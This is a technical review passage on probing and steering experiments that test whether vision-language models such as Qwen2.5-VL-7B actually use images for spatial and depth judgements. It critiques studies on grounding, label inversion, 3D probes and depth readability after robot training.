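A model can also answer a question about a picture without using the picture. Liao, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Decodable Is Not Grounded*, checked for this by replacing each image with a grey blank of the same size and keeping the question unchanged. They took their questions from *ViewSpatial-Bench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of indoor scenes, using those about where one object is relative to another from the camera's perspective. They sorted the questions by the kind of answer, had the model choose between the two opposite answers of that kind, and trained probes on the activation at the last position. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, in percent.

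| Answer | Questions | Probe | Model with image | Model with grey blank | Case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left or right | 518 | 84.9 | 82.4 | 49.4 | Grounded |
| Above or below | 376 | 94.1 | 58.5 | 59.6 | Prior |
| Front or back | 153 | 77.2 | 31.4 | 45.1 | Inverted |

In the grounded case, the model answers well with the image and falls to chance without it. In the prior case, the image makes no difference. In the inverted case, the model does worse than chance with the image and returns to about chance without it, so something in the image causes the errors.

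For above and below, where the probe's accuracy was highest, amplifying the vertical signal in the middle layers raised the model's accuracy by 21 percentage points, to 79%. The same edit raised accuracy by 19 points when a grey blank replaced the picture. Almost none of the gain depended on the picture, so a gain from steering doesn't by itself show that the edit unlocked knowledge the model had failed to use.

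Liao and colleagues attribute this to a habit of answering "above", but that can't be the whole explanation. A model that always answered "above" would get every "above" question right and every "below" question wrong, averaging 50%. Qwen2.5-VL-7B averaged 70%, with or without the image. The newer Qwen3-VL-8B averaged 94.6%, which Liao and colleagues also class as a prior. The models must therefore be able to infer many of the answers from the wording of the questions, presumably because a ceiling lamp is above a table in any room.

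The probe's 94.1% could therefore come from the names of the objects or from a visual signal that the answers don't depend on. Testing the probe on activations from grey blank images, as Zou and Marttinen did with theirs, would distinguish these possibilities, but Liao and colleagues report blank-image results only for the answers. On another benchmark, What'sUp, the same model scored 99.5% on whether one object was on or under another, but only 47.6% when given the wrong image. So the model uses vertical position when the words don't reveal the answer.

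Other replacements for the image produced the same three cases. With a real photograph from a different question, the averages were 51% for left and right, 69% for above and below, and 46% for front and back. The pattern also appeared in most of the fourteen models that Liao and colleagues tested, although the smallest were often close to chance on front and back.

The two studies seem to disagree about where the spatial information is. Liao and colleagues got poor probe scores from the image tokens and concluded that the language model assembles the signal later, outside those tokens. But they averaged over all the image tokens, which mixes the two objects. Zou and Marttinen kept the objects separate and could read their depth order with 99.7% accuracy from the image tokens that enter Qwen3-VL-8B's language model. The studies also differ in their models and questions, but the averaging alone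 could explain the disagreement.

### Are the inverted answers cue-following?

Replacing the image with a grey blank can't show whether a model uses depth or picture cues, because the blank removes both. If a model always chose the lower object as closer, its answers would depend on the image just as much as if it had judged the distances.

Following cues alone probably does not explain a score of 31%, because the cues are right more often than wrong in indoor photographs. In SUN RGB-D, judging depth by height would give the right answer for about three quarters of the pairs with a clear difference in height. A model that follows cues would score 31% only if the set of pictures were very unusual, or if the model got the depth order mostly right and then gave the opposite answer.

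The same model does well on other depth questions. These scores are averages over the two possible answers, in percent.

| Depth question | With image | Grey blank | Wrong image |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViewSpatial-Bench, front or back | 31.6 | 46.3 | 45.7 |
| 3DSRBench, which is closer to the camera | 72.8 | 56.6 | 49.4 |
| What'sUp, in front or behind | 99.5 | 50.0 | 48.5 |

So Qwen2.5-VL-7B has no general tendency to reverse depth. Liao and colleagues think the model has learned a frame of reference that conflicts with the one in ViewSpatial-Bench. The benchmark's use of "front" may be enough to cause this conflict. In everyday English, a chair in front of a table is nearer to the viewer. But Li and colleagues explain how they compute directions with the example of a person standing at a bookshelf and facing a window, where "front" is the direction the person faces. If the camera questions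 follow the same rule, "front" means farther from the camera, and a model that judges depth correctly but uses the word in its everyday sense will answer incorrectly.

That would explain several other results. Reversing the labels raises Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy from 31.6% to 68.4%, close to its 72.8% on 3DSRBench. Liao and colleagues found that the inversion generally gets worse in larger models, with InternVL3's accuracy falling from 38.1% at 2 billion parameters to 28.2% at 14 billion. With reversed labels, the larger model does better, at 71.8% against 61.9%. In Qwen3-VL-8B, rotating the activations by about 180 degrees raised accuracy from 21.4% to 77.1%, close to the 78.6% it would have scored if every original answer had been reversed.

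Liao and colleagues tried replacing "front" and "back" with "closer" and "farther", and the score stayed low, at 32.7%. They conclude that the wording isn't responsible. But if they also replaced "front" with "closer" in the answers, and "front" had meant farther, the new labels would be wrong in the same way as the old ones. Li and colleagues checked the questions by hand and removed ambiguous ones, which counts against this explanation. Comparing the 153 labels with the measured positions of the objects would show whether the labels are wrong.

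If the labels do turn out to be reversed, the inverted case would be evidence that the larger models use the image to judge depth on these questions, but it would still be unclear whether they rely on height. Sorting the questions as Min and colleagues did could show whether they do, because a model that relied heavily on height would do much worse when the closer object is the higher one.

### Steering scored by a 3D probe

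Wang and Gao (2026), in *Uncovering and Shaping the Latent Representation of 3D Scene Topology*, claim that Qwen2.5-VL-7B uses an internal map of where objects are. They showed the model short videos of coloured shapes on a floor and trained a linear probe to predict each object's coordinates from its image tokens. They then pushed an object's tokens along the probe's direction for *x*, a horizontal axis of the room, and reran the probe. Its prediction moved the intended way in 54 of 60 trials, compared with 29 of 60 for a control direction.

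This measurement is also circular, because the outcome is the probe's own output. Wang and Gao built both directions from the probe's weights, so that a push along the first would move its prediction and a push along the control would not, whether or not the model used either. The measured shifts were only about 30% to 50% of the push, so some of the model's processing may have taken place between the edit and the probe's reading. But each layer adds to the existing vectors, so copying alone could carry that much of the push forward. None of the trials tested whether the model's answers changed. They also covered only five scenes, with three objects in each, and tested *x* rather than depth.

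In another experiment, Wang and Gao did measure answers. They changed the scenes and repeated their questions, such as whether the purple sphere or the cyan cube was closer to the magenta cube. Answers to distance questions changed in 48.6% of cases when the objects swapped positions and in 41.0% when they swapped colours. They conclude that the model relies on colour where it should rely on position. But the questions identify objects by colour, so after a swap "the magenta cube" may be a different cube in a different place, or may not exist. A model with perfect spatial judgement would therefore often change its answer too.

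They also fine-tuned the model on similar scenes, with a penalty that encouraged objects close to each other to have similar activations. On VSI-Bench, a set of spatial questions about real videos, the model scored 35.6%, compared with 29.3% after the same training without the penalty. So making the activations better reflect the scene's layout can improve the answers. But the training changed the model's weights, so the gain doesn't show that the original model used its activations this way.

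### Depth readability after robot training

Hackett, Denis-Remillard and Cassou (2026), in *From Recovery to Drop-off*, compared Molmo2-ER, a vision-language model that answers questions, with MolmoAct2-LIBERO, a robot controller built from it through further training. They trained a depth probe on the image tokens after each of the 36 layers, using depth maps from Depth Anything 3 as pseudo-labels. The score is the share of pixels whose predicted depth is within 25% of the label, after adjusting each prediction's scale and shift.

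The probes did worse on the robot model at every layer. The difference was largest at the last layer, where the original model scored 0.752 and the robot model 0.506. Over the last eight layers, the original model's score rose by 0.040 while the robot model's fell by 0.123.

Hackett and colleagues then switched off parts of the network and trained new probes on the last layer. Switching off the small per-position networks in the last three layers raised the robot model's score from 0.506 to 0.584. Switching off attention in those layers raised it by only 0.031, and switching off the same small networks in the original model raised its score by 0.015. The later layers of the robot model therefore make depth harder to read, though removing their contribution closes only about a third of the gap to the original model. The probe has 41.8 million parameters and was trained only once per condition,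 so small differences could be noise.

All of these tests measure how well a probe can read depth, and Hackett and colleagues make no claim about how well the robot performs. A drop in the probe's score could mean that robot training damaged something the robot needs, or that the last layers now compute actions after earlier layers have already used the depth. Feature quality and performance can move in opposite directions. In Meng and colleagues' diffusion transformer, switching off some of the small networks made its features better for matching but its predictions worse.

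The lowest score, 0.506, also comes from the image tokens after layer 36, which may not affect the robot. The part of MolmoAct2 that produces movements reads the keys and values in each layer's attention. In a standard transformer, a layer computes these from its input, before its own small network runs. If MolmoAct2 does the same, nothing reads the image tokens after layer 36, so the drop to 0.506 there could not affect the robot's movements. The decline over the preceding layers could, and testing whether it does would require switching off the same networks while the robot carries out its tasks and counting how often it succeeds.
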